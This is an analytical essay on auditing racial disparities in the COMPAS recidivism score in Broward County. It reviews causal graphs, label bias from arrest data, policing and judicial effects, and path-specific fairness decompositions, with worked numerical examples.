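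People who leave Florida are a more serious concern. The criminal records come from Broward County and the prison records from the state, so, as Barenstein notes, it is unclear whether an arrest elsewhere would appear. Someone who moved away could therefore appear arrest-free until 2016. If white low-band defendants were more likely to leave, their curve would look better than it should, and the error would grow with time, much like the gap Han and colleagues found. Nobody has shown that this happened, but linking the data to arrest records from other states could show whether it did.

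Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly in *It's COMPASlicated* that datasets like this one are poorly suited to comparing fairness methods. They object that the two-year follow-up continues after a defendant's case has closed, when a new arrest should prompt a new assessment instead of counting against the old one. This objection matters less here than for a study of pretrial release, because Han and colleagues ask about life after release in general. ProPublica also quotes Northpointe's own guide as saying that the score predicts new offences within two years. But the later a gap appears in the follow-up, the less likely the court's original response to the score is still in force.

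Bao and colleagues also warn about how race is recorded, citing a study in which officers' racial designations were inconsistent for everyone except people recorded as Black. The Broward data use the sheriff's office's classification, which suits a study of perceived race better than defendants' own descriptions would. However, the white group is less reliably defined than the Black group because the sheriff's office treats Hispanic as a race. One officer might record a defendant as white while another would record the same person as Hispanic, which would exclude them from the comparison.

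Detention is the hardest fault to assess. Researchers can observe time to rearrest only for people who are released, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of datasets in the field, notes that the COMPAS data do not clearly indicate who was detained before trial. The appendix to *It's COMPASlicated* adds that it is difficult to tell how ProPublica handled people in jail, and that removing them could exclude many people with high scores. If judges detained Black defendants in the high band more readily than white defendants who were about as likely to be rearrested, the Black defendants they released would tend to be those least likely to be rearrested. A real gap in that band could then shrink or disappear from the data. Judges probably detain fewer people in the low band, so the distortion should be smaller there. Detention could therefore partly explain why the gap looks largest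 among defendants with low scores.

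## Is the remaining gap due to context, policing or court decisions?

Living conditions, policing and court decisions could each lead police to rearrest Black defendants sooner than white defendants with the same score. Han and colleagues still found a difference within the low band when they compared only defendants with the same score out of ten (p = 0.033), so the width of the band does not fully explain the gap, although this evidence was weaker than in their main test. If living conditions matter, context affects time to rearrest (U → τ). If officers or judges respond to a defendant's perceived race (D), the graph needs the arrow from D that Han and colleagues leave out.

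### Moving away from home

Released people who move away may be the ones most determined to avoid another arrest, so comparing them with those who go home does not reveal the effect of a neighbourhood. Hurricane Katrina reduced this problem in August 2005 by damaging many of the New Orleans neighbourhoods where former prisoners usually lived, so that some had to settle elsewhere whatever their plans. *A Natural Experiment on Residential Change and Recidivism* (Kirk, 2009) used the storm to estimate the effect of moving, and found that moving substantially lowered a parolee's chance of going back to prison. *The impact of residential change and housing stability on recidivism* (Kirk, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) put the reduction at 15 percentage points for people who left their home parish, the Louisiana equivalent of a county. For comparison, the Office of Justice Programs, an agency of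 the US Justice Department, reports that almost 40% of those who returned to their home parishes were in some form of detention within a year.

The estimate is right only if Katrina affected reincarceration solely by changing where people lived. This is uncertain because the storm also disrupted the police, the courts and the parole system in New Orleans. The estimate is still much better evidence than an ordinary comparison of parolees who moved with those who stayed. A parolee can go back to prison for breaking a parole condition as well as for a new crime, so the result supports an arrow from context to τ, to τ′ (the time to a non-criminal return to custody), or to both. Any of these would contradict Han and colleagues' null hypothesis.

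It is less clear which part of context made the difference. The Office of Justice Programs' summary suggests that moving can help even when the new neighbourhood is no better for jobs or income. Kirk attributes this to people leaving behind the friends and opportunities that had helped get them into trouble. They also leave behind the local officers who know them, so some of the benefit could come from less police attention.

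Kirk and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect in an experiment. Their pilot in Maryland offered six months of free housing to men leaving prison. In the first round, they randomly assigned six men to housing in a different part of the state and nine to housing near their old homes. Police rearrested none of the 15 within a year, compared with 5 of 23 men who had left prison shortly before the experiment and received no housing. If five of the 38 men were rearrested at random, all five would be among the 23 about 7% of the time. The 23 had also not been randomly assigned. A second round compared eight men offered housing elsewhere with seven who received none. Rearrest in the pilot was lower among the men assigned to move, but only half of them took up the housing, and Kirk and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

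### Can context account for the racial gap?

Every participant in the Maryland pilot was Black, so the results cannot show whether housing explains a difference between Black and white defendants. A condition can explain such a difference only if it affects rearrest and is more common in one group than in the other.

In Broward's low band, police rearrested 22.6% of Black defendants and 17.3% of white defendants, a gap of 5.3 percentage points. Suppose one harmful condition raises the chance of rearrest by 15 points, the Katrina estimate. To produce the whole gap, it would have to be 5.3/0.15 ≈ 35 percentage points more common among Black defendants in the band. If it added only 7.5 points, the difference would have to be about 71 points, which is hard to believe for any single condition. Several conditions together could produce the gap more easily. The 15 points may be too high for Broward,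 since Kirk studied people leaving prison and many low-band defendants had probably never been in prison.

Han and colleagues rely on two other studies to connect context with their results. One of them, Jacobs and Skeem (2021), found that neighbourhood disadvantage and disorder increase recidivism among people at relatively low individual risk, but not among those at higher risk. Han and colleagues see this as consistent with a racial gap that is clearest in the low-risk band. The match is suggestive, but the Broward data do not establish that the gap differs between bands, so there may be no pattern to explain. Disadvantaged neighbourhoods may also have more police patrols. If so, a study that measures recidivism by arrests will attribute some of the patrols' effect to disadvantage.

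The other study is a field experiment by Castillo, Linardi and Petrie (2024). According to Han and colleagues, encouraging people to use reentry support services reduced rearrest, with the largest benefit among Black participants. Because researchers can vary encouragement, this is fairly direct evidence for the arrow U → τ. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the racial gap, because a service can help Black participants most even if lack of the service did not cause their higher rearrest rate.

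Since the graph has no arrow from D to τ, it can explain the larger benefit for Black participants only if they differ from white participants in score or in other living conditions. That is plausible, but support might also help by keeping people away from places where officers would react to their race, and representing this would require an arrow from D to τ.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

Police learn of only some offences and make arrests for only some of those. If people offend at random times and each offence has the same chance of leading to an arrest, then

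rate of rearrest = rate of offending × chance of arrest per offence

In the low band, Black defendants were rearrested at about 1.25 times the rate of white defendants. The difference could therefore reflect more offending, a higher chance of arrest per offence, or both, and the Broward records are not enough to tell which.

In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) found that white offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for violent crime, the opposite of what many people expect. They analysed about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and each of the two was either Black or white. Overall, 56% of incidents with a white offender led to an arrest, compared with 42% of those with a Black offender.

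| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the difference is geographical. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But pooling the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points in arrest rates, because so many of the Black offenders were in Memphis, where the arrest rate was lower. Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's figures.

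Fogliato and colleagues give two possible reasons why police forces that deal with more Black offenders make arrests less often. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Police treatment of victims could matter a great deal because most violent crime involves a victim and offender of the same race. When the victim and offender were of different races, arrest rates for Black and white offenders were within 2 percentage points of each other for every offence except robbery.

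Some disparity remained within individual police forces, usually with higher arrest rates for white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues used logistic regression to adjust for the circumstances of each incident. After adjustment, a white offender's odds of arrest for robbery were about 1.27 times a Black offender's, and the odds for assault were almost equal. The researchers then re-estimated the regressions on different mixes of incidents. A correctly specified model would give roughly the same estimate each time, but the estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size and sometimes in direction. White offenders were typically more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but this pattern was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that such regressions cannot show the causal effect of race.

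The differences between cities support the arrow U → τ, because the chance of arrest depends on where an offence happens. The differences within police forces are weak evidence for D → τ, and are mostly in the unexpected direction. If arrests in Broward followed the overall figures for the 16 states, the chance of arrest would be 42/56 = 0.75 times as high for Black offenders, and a rearrest ratio of 1.25 would imply an offending ratio of 1.67. That figure is not a reliable estimate for Broward, because Florida is not one of the 16 states, much of the national difference lies between cities, and most new arrests in the Broward data are not for violence. But the calculation shows that correcting for unequal policing would not necessarily shrink the gap.

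Offences that police discover themselves differ from those that victims report. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police often find through patrols and stops. Perceived race could therefore lead to earlier rearrest for some offences and later rearrest for others.

### Traffic stops before and after dark

Traffic stops can help isolate an officer's reaction to race, but most comparisons are hard to interpret because nobody knows the racial mix of the drivers an officer could have stopped. Grogger and Ridgeway's "veil of darkness" test (2006) avoids this problem by comparing stops made in daylight with stops made after dark, when a driver's race is harder to see. At half past six in the evening it is light in summer and dark in winter, but the people driving home from work are much the same. If officers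 use race in deciding whom to stop, Black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight than in darkness.

Suppose that Black drivers account for 30% of stops at that time when it is light and 25% when it is dark. If the mix of drivers and their behaviour do not change, daylight makes a Black driver's chance of a stop, relative to a white driver's, larger by a factor of

(0.30/0.70) / (0.25/0.75) ≈ 1.29

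Grogger and Ridgeway found little evidence of racial profiling in Oakland, California. Pierson and colleagues (2020) later applied the test to a much larger set of traffic stops from across the United States and found that Black drivers were less likely to be stopped after dark, which suggests bias in decisions to stop. Both results can be right, since police forces differ. The test can miss bias because streetlights let officers see some drivers at night, and officers may guess a driver's race from the car or the neighbourhood. It can also suggest bias where there is none if Black and white drivers change their driving differently after dark.

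A racial difference that depends on daylight is hard to attribute to housing or jobs, which do not change at sunset. The test also compares stops at the same hour of the day, which largely holds the drivers' circumstances constant, so it supports an effect that starts at D. That effect matters for τ only if a stop leads to an arrest for a new offence. ProPublica excluded traffic tickets from its count of rearrests, so most stops would not affect the Broward outcome, but a stop that turned up drugs could end in an arrest that counts.

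An auditor could look for an effect of policing in Broward by grouping the new arrests according to how they began. Police usually learn of burglaries and assaults from a victim's call, and of drug possession from a stop or search. If the racial gap appeared only in arrests that began with a stop or search, policing would be a more likely explanation. A gap in both groups would be harder to interpret, because callers may also respond to race.

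### Arrests on both sides of the comparison

Arrests affect the score as well as the outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the term "label bias" for the systematic error from predicting a proxy, such as arrest, in place of an unobserved outcome, such as crime. They show that this error can make a person's neighbourhood predict arrest and crime in opposite directions.

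Suppose two defendants each have one prior arrest, but police make an arrest for half of all offences where the first lives and for a quarter where the second lives. A single arrest suggests about two past offences for the first defendant and four for the second. If both defendants' offending then moves halfway towards an average of three offences, they will commit about 2.5 and 3.5 offences over the next period, and police will arrest them about 1.25 and 0.88 times. The defendant in the more heavily policed area therefore has more new arrests despite committing fewer offences.

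The paper's model has the same structure. Write Z for the level of enforcement in a neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ for past and future offending, and A₀ and A₁ for past and future arrests, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Leaving out the random terms,

B₀ = βZ,  B₁ = βZ

A₀ = αZ + γB₀,  A₁ = αZ + γB₁

The random terms in the two offending equations have covariance δ, because people who offend more than average at one time tend to do so later. Past arrests are a collider, because both enforcement and past offending affect them. In the simulation, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set α, γ and δ to 0.4. If neighbourhood has no effect on offending (β = 0), among people with equal past arrests, one extra standard deviation of enforcement predicts 0.37 standard deviations more future arrests and 0.08 standard deviations less future offending. The two predictions have opposite signs until β exceeds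 about 0.09.

A COMPAS band is a rougher version of A₀, because the score depends partly on the criminal record. If Black defendants in the low band are more likely than white defendants in it to come from heavily policed areas, they could have more new arrests while committing fewer crimes. This could happen without any officer reacting to an individual's race. Omitting the arrow from race to outcome could then be correct, and Han and colleagues' test would correctly point to context. But housing vouchers and job programmes might do little to reduce the gap, because the part of context causing it would be where the county sends its patrols. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of drug dealing in Seattle in which concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black dealers than for white ones.

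To see how much label bias matters in practice, they took 25,918 felony cases from a large American county and trained two models to predict rearrest. One used age and the number of past arrests. The other added whether the current arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The county had no record of actual offending, so they simulated it with

Pr(new offence) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

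where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. The model without the district predicted offending better when ρ was negative, and the model with it did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. Arrest records cannot reveal the value of ρ, so the choice between the models depends on an assumption.

In medicine, researchers can sometimes check predictions against the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models that select patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. At every programme size they tried, the model without past costs and demographic details found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. Auditors of the Broward data have no similar measure of crime.

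### Judges who see the same score

The score band can stand in for the court's decision only if judges treat Black and white defendants in the same band alike. Albright (2019) studied this in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without cash bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that racial disparities in felony sentencing grew in the courts that used risk scores most, relative to other courts. The Kentucky result supports an arrow from race to the judge's decision, and so an effect of D on rearrest if that decision changes what happens after release. The Virginia result is harder to place in the graph, because disparities can also grow when judges apply the scores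 evenly and Black defendants have higher scores.

Both studies are observational, as Imai and colleagues point out, and judges have information that the datasets lack. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge had a police affidavit describing how the arrest came about, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area. If Black defendants have less secure jobs on average, a judge who weighs employment will treat them more harshly without reacting to their race. The causal graph represents this as an effect of context on the decision.

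Imai and colleagues' experiment in Dane County varied whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. Their counts for men show how often the judge set cash bail instead of accepting a signed promise to return:

| | Judge saw the assessment | Judge did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white men given cash bail | 110 of 368 (29.9%) | 105 of 366 (28.7%) |
| White men given cash bail | 100 of 376 (26.6%) | 92 of 381 (24.1%) |
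| Gap | 3.3 points | 4.5 points |

Showing the judge the assessment reduced the gap by about 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of about 10 points to an increase of about 8. The trial therefore cannot rule out a substantial effect in either direction. It also does not measure how the judge responded to race, because the experiment varied whether the judge saw the assessment, and the gap is not adjusted for risk.

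The same trial also supports Han and colleagues' conclusion about context. New criminal activity followed in 27% of cases when the judge saw the assessment and 28% when the judge did not, so the court's use of the score seems to have made little difference to later behaviour. Among white defendants in Broward, police rearrested 17% of those in the low band and 37% of those in the high band. Under the null hypothesis, context has no effect on rearrest, so only the arrow M → τ, which represents the court's response to the score, could produce this difference. If that response matters as little in Broward as it seemed to in Dane County, then the score must predict rearrest mainly because the two share causes, such as age, past behaviour and living conditions. The comparison does not depend on the missing arrow from race, because it includes only white defendants. It shows that context in this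 very broad sense affects rearrest, but not that it produces the racial gap.

Returns to custody offer another way to check whether court decisions explain the gap. Han and colleagues treated rearrest and non-criminal return to custody as competing events, meaning that whichever comes first prevents the other from being observed. In the low band, the share of defendants rearrested was up to 6.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants, but there was no detectable racial difference in returns to custody in any band. This counts against explanations based on supervision, because more Black defendants should have returned to custody for missed appointments if judges had placed them under much closer supervision or probation officers had been much quicker to report them. It does not count against the explanation that judges set higher bail for Black defendants and so keep them in jail longer,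 since a few extra weeks there can make someone lose a job and lead to rearrest much later.

### Adding police and court decisions to the graph

An officer's or judge's reaction to perceived race is an effect of D, so it cannot be part of context. Han and colleagues could instead give such reactions their own nodes. Write J for the court's decision on release and supervision, C for what the defendant does afterwards, and E for the response of callers and police. One possible graph is:

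D → J,  M → J,  U → J

J → C,  U → C

C → E,  D → E,  U → E,  J → E

E → τ

The graph still has no arrow from D to τ, but it now allows for unequal treatment. The assumption about behaviour is that race does not affect offending once context and the court's decision are fixed, so there is no arrow from D to C. This assumption is much easier to defend than the claim that nobody's reaction to race affects the time to rearrest, and Han and colleagues made a similar one in their 2024 policing study.

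With J and E added to the graph, the original test no longer isolates context. Even if context affects nothing after the score, race can still affect rearrest within a band through J and E, so the curves for Black and white defendants can differ. To rule out those paths, an auditor needs information about each new node.

| Node | What an auditor would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Court decision (J) | Bail, supervision conditions and days in jail for each defendant | Judges also act on what they hear about work, family and the arrest |
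| Offending (C) | Self-reports or another measure that does not depend on arrest | Long-term surveys mostly cover young people in a few places |
| Response of callers and police (E) | Emergency calls, stops and patrols, linked to each defendant | Most of these records describe incidents and do not follow people over time |

Bail and jail records should be the easiest to obtain, because courts and jails already keep them. But race and context both affect the decision, J, so J is a collider, like the score band. An auditor who holds J fixed therefore also needs to know what the judge knew about the defendant.

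Offending is the hardest to measure. The database that Fogliato and colleagues used includes crimes that did not lead to an arrest, but it has no identifiers for offenders, so researchers cannot use it to track released defendants. It also omits crimes that victims never report, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police. Researchers can measure some offences better. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a study that estimated drivers' speeds from the movement of their mobile phones. It found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for actual speeding.

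Records of calls and stops would help with the last node, but as with New Orleans in the 2024 policing study, they may not show whether callers or police are responsible for a disparity. Han and colleagues contrast this with airport security, where everyone goes through the same check and nobody chooses whom to report. Supervision after release sometimes works similarly. If a county gives every supervised defendant the same schedule of drug tests, the results measure drug use regardless of whom officers stop. Black and white defendants in the same band might fail those tests equally often while police arrest the Black defendants more often for drug possession. Living conditions would then be a poor explanation for that part of the gap. Differences in where police patrol could still explain the extra arrests, so the auditor would need to compare people living in the same areas before attributing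 them to officers' reactions to race.

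## What do audits find when the arrow is kept?

Other auditors include the arrow from race (D) to rearrest that Han and colleagues leave out, and try to measure its effect. Their results are easy to misread because many concern a different arrow, from race to the score (D → M). Either arrow can exist without the other. Police can arrest Black people more readily even when the tool is race-blind, and a tool might add a point to every Black defendant's score in a county where race has no effect on rearrest.

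### Does the COMPAS score depend on race?

ProPublica's regression found a racial difference in scores that age and criminal record did not explain. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that ProPublica handled age badly. They looked at the lowest COMPAS score at each age, since the people who received it probably had little besides age raising their scores. These minimum scores followed a curve, although Northpointe had described the score as linear in age. They subtracted the curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race hardly improved the predictions. They conclude that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

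A crude adjustment for age can produce a racial difference in scores even when the tool ignores race. Suppose a tool gives 8 points to a 19-year-old and 6 points to a 24-year-old, regardless of race. Suppose also that among defendants under 25, 70% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants are 19, and the rest are 24. The average score is then 7.4 for the Black defendants and 6.8 for the white defendants. A regression that treats everyone under 25 as the same age would attribute the 0.6-point difference to race.

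Rudin and colleagues found a formula without race that fits about as well as one with it, but this does not show that race has no effect on the score. COMPAS also uses questionnaire answers that the Broward data do not include, and some of those may differ by race. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza disputed the study on Northpointe's behalf in the commentary *Setting the Record Straight*, and Rudin and colleagues replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). The company maintains that most questionnaire items are not predictors of risk. If so, race has fewer routes into the score, but nobody outside the company can check this claim without the formula. Secrecy also makes odd scores hard to explain. The 2018 version of Rudin and colleagues' paper lists people with significant criminal histories and low scores for violence. Those low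 scores could result from the formula or from errors in the input data.

A legal study, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), reached a very different result. It used three causal methods and estimated that being Black raised the score by 12% to 19%. Weighting counts some people more than others in the averages, so that Black defendants and everyone else become similar in age and other recorded characteristics. Matching compares each Black defendant with similar people of other races and discards those without a good match. A causal forest builds many decision trees, each of which sorts people into similar groups and compares scores by race within them.

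All three methods can adjust only for variables in the data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location, but their list of variables contains no count of prior arrests, no income and no neighbourhood. Their estimate therefore probably includes any effect that runs from race through the criminal record to the score, and it could be right even if Rudin and colleagues are right too. The list does contain the recommended level of supervision, which is likely to be a consequence of the score. If it is, adjusting for it would distort the estimate. The 60,789 rows also appear to represent about 20,000 assessments, each with three scores, so an analysis that treats the rows as separate people will look more precise than it is.

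Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that algorithms amplify the bias in their data. The ratio they use to compare the groups' classifications, where 1 would mean equal treatment, was 0.48 in the data and 0.38 in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on that data. But the outcome in the data is the COMPAS score, so the regression was learning to imitate COMPAS. Its predictions do not show what COMPAS itself does with biased arrest records.

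### Changing one person's race

Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017. A score is counterfactually fair if a person with characteristics x and race d would have had the same chance of each score under either race:

Pr(M = m if D = 0 | x, d) = Pr(M = m if D = 1 | x, d)

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation with an imaginary tax authority that uses income to predict fraud. In the paper's model, income on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.5, plus 0.2 for people born locally, plus a personal factor. Bob is local and has an income of 0.9, so his personal factor is 0.2. If Bob were an immigrant with the same personal factor, his income would be 0.7. The authority's tool is counterfactually fair to Bob if it gives the same prediction at both incomes.

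The tool never uses nationality, but it could still fail because nationality affects income. By the same reasoning, a risk score that uses prior arrests will usually fail if race affects arrests. Many people would find this too strict, since it rules out almost any use of a criminal record.

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of race along paths that the analyst considers unacceptable. To measure the effect along one path, called a path-specific effect, the analyst changes race on that path only. For example, the analyst could give the scoring formula the criminal record a white defendant would have had if Black, while the formula otherwise still treats the defendant as white. Nabi and Shpitser then fit a model that stays as close to the data as possible while keeping the unacceptable effects within narrow limits.

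### The standard fairness model

Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model, which sorts the other variables into confounders (Z) and mediators (W), has an arrow from race to the outcome. For COMPAS, Z is age and gender, and W is juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge. Write Y = 1 for rearrest within two years, or τ ≤ 2. The graph is

D ⇠⇢ Z,  D → W,  Z → W,  D → Y,  Z → Y,  W → Y

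and the same arrows lead to the risk prediction when an auditor studies that instead.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, divide the gap in rearrest rates into three parts. Let D be 0 for white and 1 for non-white defendants, and let Y₁ be the outcome if race is set to 1. Y₁,W₀ is the outcome if race is set to 1 but the mediators keep the values they would have had with race set to 0. Then

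Direct = Pr(Y₁,W₀ = 1 | D = 0) − Pr(Y₀ = 1 | D = 0)

Indirect = Pr(Y₁ = 1 | D = 0) − Pr(Y₁,W₀ = 1 | D = 0)

Spurious = Pr(Y₁ = 1 | D = 1) − Pr(Y₁ = 1 | D = 0)

The original definitions give the indirect and spurious parts the opposite sign and subtract them. With the signs used here, the three parts add up to the observed gap, Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1) − Pr(Y = 1 | D = 0).

Changing the white defendants' race but not their criminal records gives the direct part, and then changing their records too gives the indirect part. The spurious part is the difference that remains between them and the actual non-white defendants after both changes, because the two groups also differ in age and gender.

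If the graph is right, an auditor can compute all three from observed frequencies. Write p(d, z, w) for the rearrest rate among people with race d, confounders z and mediators w, and sum over z and w:

Direct = Σ [p(1, z, w) − p(0, z, w)] × Pr(w | D = 0, z) × Pr(z | D = 0)

Indirect = Σ p(1, z, w) × [Pr(w | D = 1, z) − Pr(w | D = 0, z)] × Pr(z | D = 0)

Spurious = Σ p(1, z, w) × Pr(w | D = 1, z) × [Pr(z | D = 1) − Pr(z | D = 0)]

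Suppose a defendant's chance of rearrest is 10%, plus 20 percentage points if they are young, 30 if they have a long record and 5 if they are Black. Among Black defendants, 60% are young and, at every age, 50% have long records. For white defendants, the shares are 40% and 30%. The rearrest rate is then 42% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, a gap of 15 points. The direct part of the gap is 5 points, the indirect part, through records, is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, and the spurious part, due to age, is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.

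When there are several confounders, an auditor may want to know how much each contributes. In *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) take the difference between the probability of Y when race is observed and when race is set, Pr(Y | D = d) − Pr(Y | do(D = d)), and split it by removing the link between race and one confounder at a time. In Broward, this could separate the contribution of age from that of gender.

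### The estimates for Broward County

The table gives Plečko and Bareinboim's estimates in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean higher rates for non-white defendants. The last column is for a predictor they designed to remove the direct and indirect effects of race.

| Part of the gap | Actual rearrest | Northpointe's predictions | Their own predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 6.00 ± 2.96 | −0.72 ± 1.11 |
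| Indirect | 5.06 ± 1.24 | 7.73 ± 1.53 | 0.25 ± 1.98 |
| Spurious | 3.17 ± 1.53 | 3.75 ± 1.58 | 2.75 ± 1.22 |
| Sum | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

They detected a direct effect of race on the predictions but not on rearrest. The estimated direct effect on rearrest, which is represented by the arrow that Han and colleagues leave out, is close to zero, although the interval runs from about −2.7 to 2.5 points.

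If the direct effect on rearrest is small, a tool would gain little accuracy by depending directly on race. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, show that in a linear model with two groups of equal size, removing a direct effect of size α from the predictions adds α²/2 to the mean squared error. An effect of 5 percentage points would add 0.00125, whereas predicting the average rearrest rate of 45% for everyone would give an error of about 0.25.

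The gap in Northpointe's predictions is about twice the gap in rearrest, but this does not prove that the tool exaggerates the difference in risk. Suppose everyone in one group has a 45% chance of rearrest and everyone in another has a 55% chance. A tool that labelled people above 50% as high-risk would turn a 10-point gap in rearrest into a 100-point gap in labels. The exact size of the effects on the predictions is somewhat uncertain, because the figure of 17.48 points is much larger than the 9 points that Plečko and Bareinboim gave for high-risk classification in 2022.

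The average estimate for rearrest is near zero, which gives some support to leaving out the direct arrow from race to rearrest, but it could hide opposite effects for different offences. The non-white group also combines Black, Hispanic and other defendants, whom police may treat differently from one another.

The estimate suggests that the gap Han and colleagues found in the low band may come from differences in age and criminal record within the band. They compared defendants with similar scores, whereas Plečko and Bareinboim compared people with the same age, gender, record and charge, a comparison in which the gap may disappear. If so, the null hypothesis would still be false, because Han and colleagues' context (U) has to include such differences. But better housing and more jobs after release would not necessarily close the gap.

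### When the direct arrow stands for context

In Chiappa and Isaac's graph, the arrow from race to rearrest represents unrecorded neighbourhood, so it includes some of what Han and colleagues assign to U.

The invented county with heavily policed neighbourhoods shows how the labels shift. Race has no direct effect there, and all of the 6-point racial gap in rearrest comes from where people live. The standard fairness model would divide this gap in one of three ways, depending on the auditor's data and assumptions:

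| Neighbourhood in the audit | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded, treated as a confounder | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Recorded, treated as a mediator | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Finding a large direct effect in Broward would therefore not refute Han and colleagues, since neighbourhood could explain all of it. The near-zero estimate is more informative because it suggests that neighbourhood and people's reactions to race together make little difference once age, gender, record and charge are held fixed, unless their effects cancel or the estimate is biased.

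The estimated direct effect could easily be biased. Plečko and Bareinboim's formulas identify the effects only if, after adjusting for age and gender, no hidden variable confounds the relationships between race, record and rearrest. This condition fails if something unrecorded affects both earlier and later arrests. The criminal record is then a collider, and comparing people with equal records distorts the estimate of the direct effect.

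Suppose half of Black defendants and half of white defendants offend often, and the rest rarely. The court does not know which defendants offend often. Within two years, police rearrest 60% of frequent offenders and 20% of the others, regardless of race. But in the past, police were quicker to arrest Black people, which added 30 percentage points to their chance of having a long record.

| | White | Black |
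|---|---|---|
| Frequent offenders with a long record | 50% | 80% |
| Other defendants with a long record | 10% | 40% |
| Rearrest rate, long record | 53% | 47% |
| Rearrest rate, short record | 34% | 30% |

Race has no direct effect on rearrest in this county, and the overall rearrest rate is 40% in both groups. Yet Black defendants have lower rearrest rates at each level of record, because their records exaggerate how often they offend. Averaged over the white defendants' records, the estimated direct effect is

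0.3 × (46.7% − 53.3%) + 0.7 × (30.0% − 34.3%) = −5 points

Suppose that police also treat people unequally after release, so that being seen as Black adds 5 points to any person's chance of rearrest. The estimated direct effect would be exactly zero, because past discrimination in the records would hide the present discrimination from an auditor. The estimate of −0.08 points in Broward could have arisen this way.

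### Allowing for hidden causes and uncertain graphs

One response is partial identification, which means reporting a range of possible effects instead of a single number. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, apply it to the COMPAS score, coding race as Black or not and counting a score above 5 as high. They use an algorithm that searches the data for independencies and keeps every graph that fits them, including graphs with hidden common causes. They then rule out some graphs using background knowledge, such as that prior arrests do not affect a person's race.

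Rho and colleagues then consider many ways in which hidden variables could have produced the data. They prove that a hidden variable needs only a limited number of values to represent these possibilities. With four observed variables that each have two values, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 hidden values are enough to reproduce the data and the effect of interest. A computer draws thousands of models that fit the data and calculates the effect in each. For the direct effect of being over 30, the 95% interval runs from a 24-percentage-point decrease in the chance of a high score to a 0.1-point increase. The interval is wide because the data are compatible with very different hidden causes.

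The results for race look more precise because race affects nothing in the graph. With no directed path from race to the score, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, and the entire observed gap of 25 points has to be spurious. The interval for the spurious part, 23 to 28 points, mostly reflects the limited sample. Rho and colleagues describe the spurious part as the rise in a non-Black person's chance of a high score if that person had been Black, but in their graph, changing the person's race would not change the score.

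This conflicts with the 6-point direct effect on Northpointe's predictions in the earlier study, which Bareinboim also co-wrote. The earlier study assumed an arrow from race to the prediction and no hidden causes, while Rho and colleagues allowed hidden common causes wherever the data did not rule them out. They acknowledge that a different search algorithm or different variable definitions could change the graph.

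Valério and colleagues average over many graphs instead of choosing one. They resample the Broward data 100 times, learn the graphs that fit each sample, and repeat the fairness calculation in every graph. They audit three prediction tools they trained themselves, not COMPAS. The tools don't use race, but they all use prior convictions. When they required race, age and sex to come before the other variables, the researchers obtained 352 graphs. On average, changing white defendants to Black reversed between 27% and 42% of predictions of no reoffending, depending on the tool.

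The results hardly varied between graphs. For one tool, the share was 28.8%, as were both ends of its 95% interval. This precision is misleading because Valério and colleagues assume there are no hidden variables. Their interval shows how much the answer depends on the arrows between recorded variables. Neighbourhood is missing from all 352 graphs, so averaging over them does not reduce any bias caused by leaving it out.

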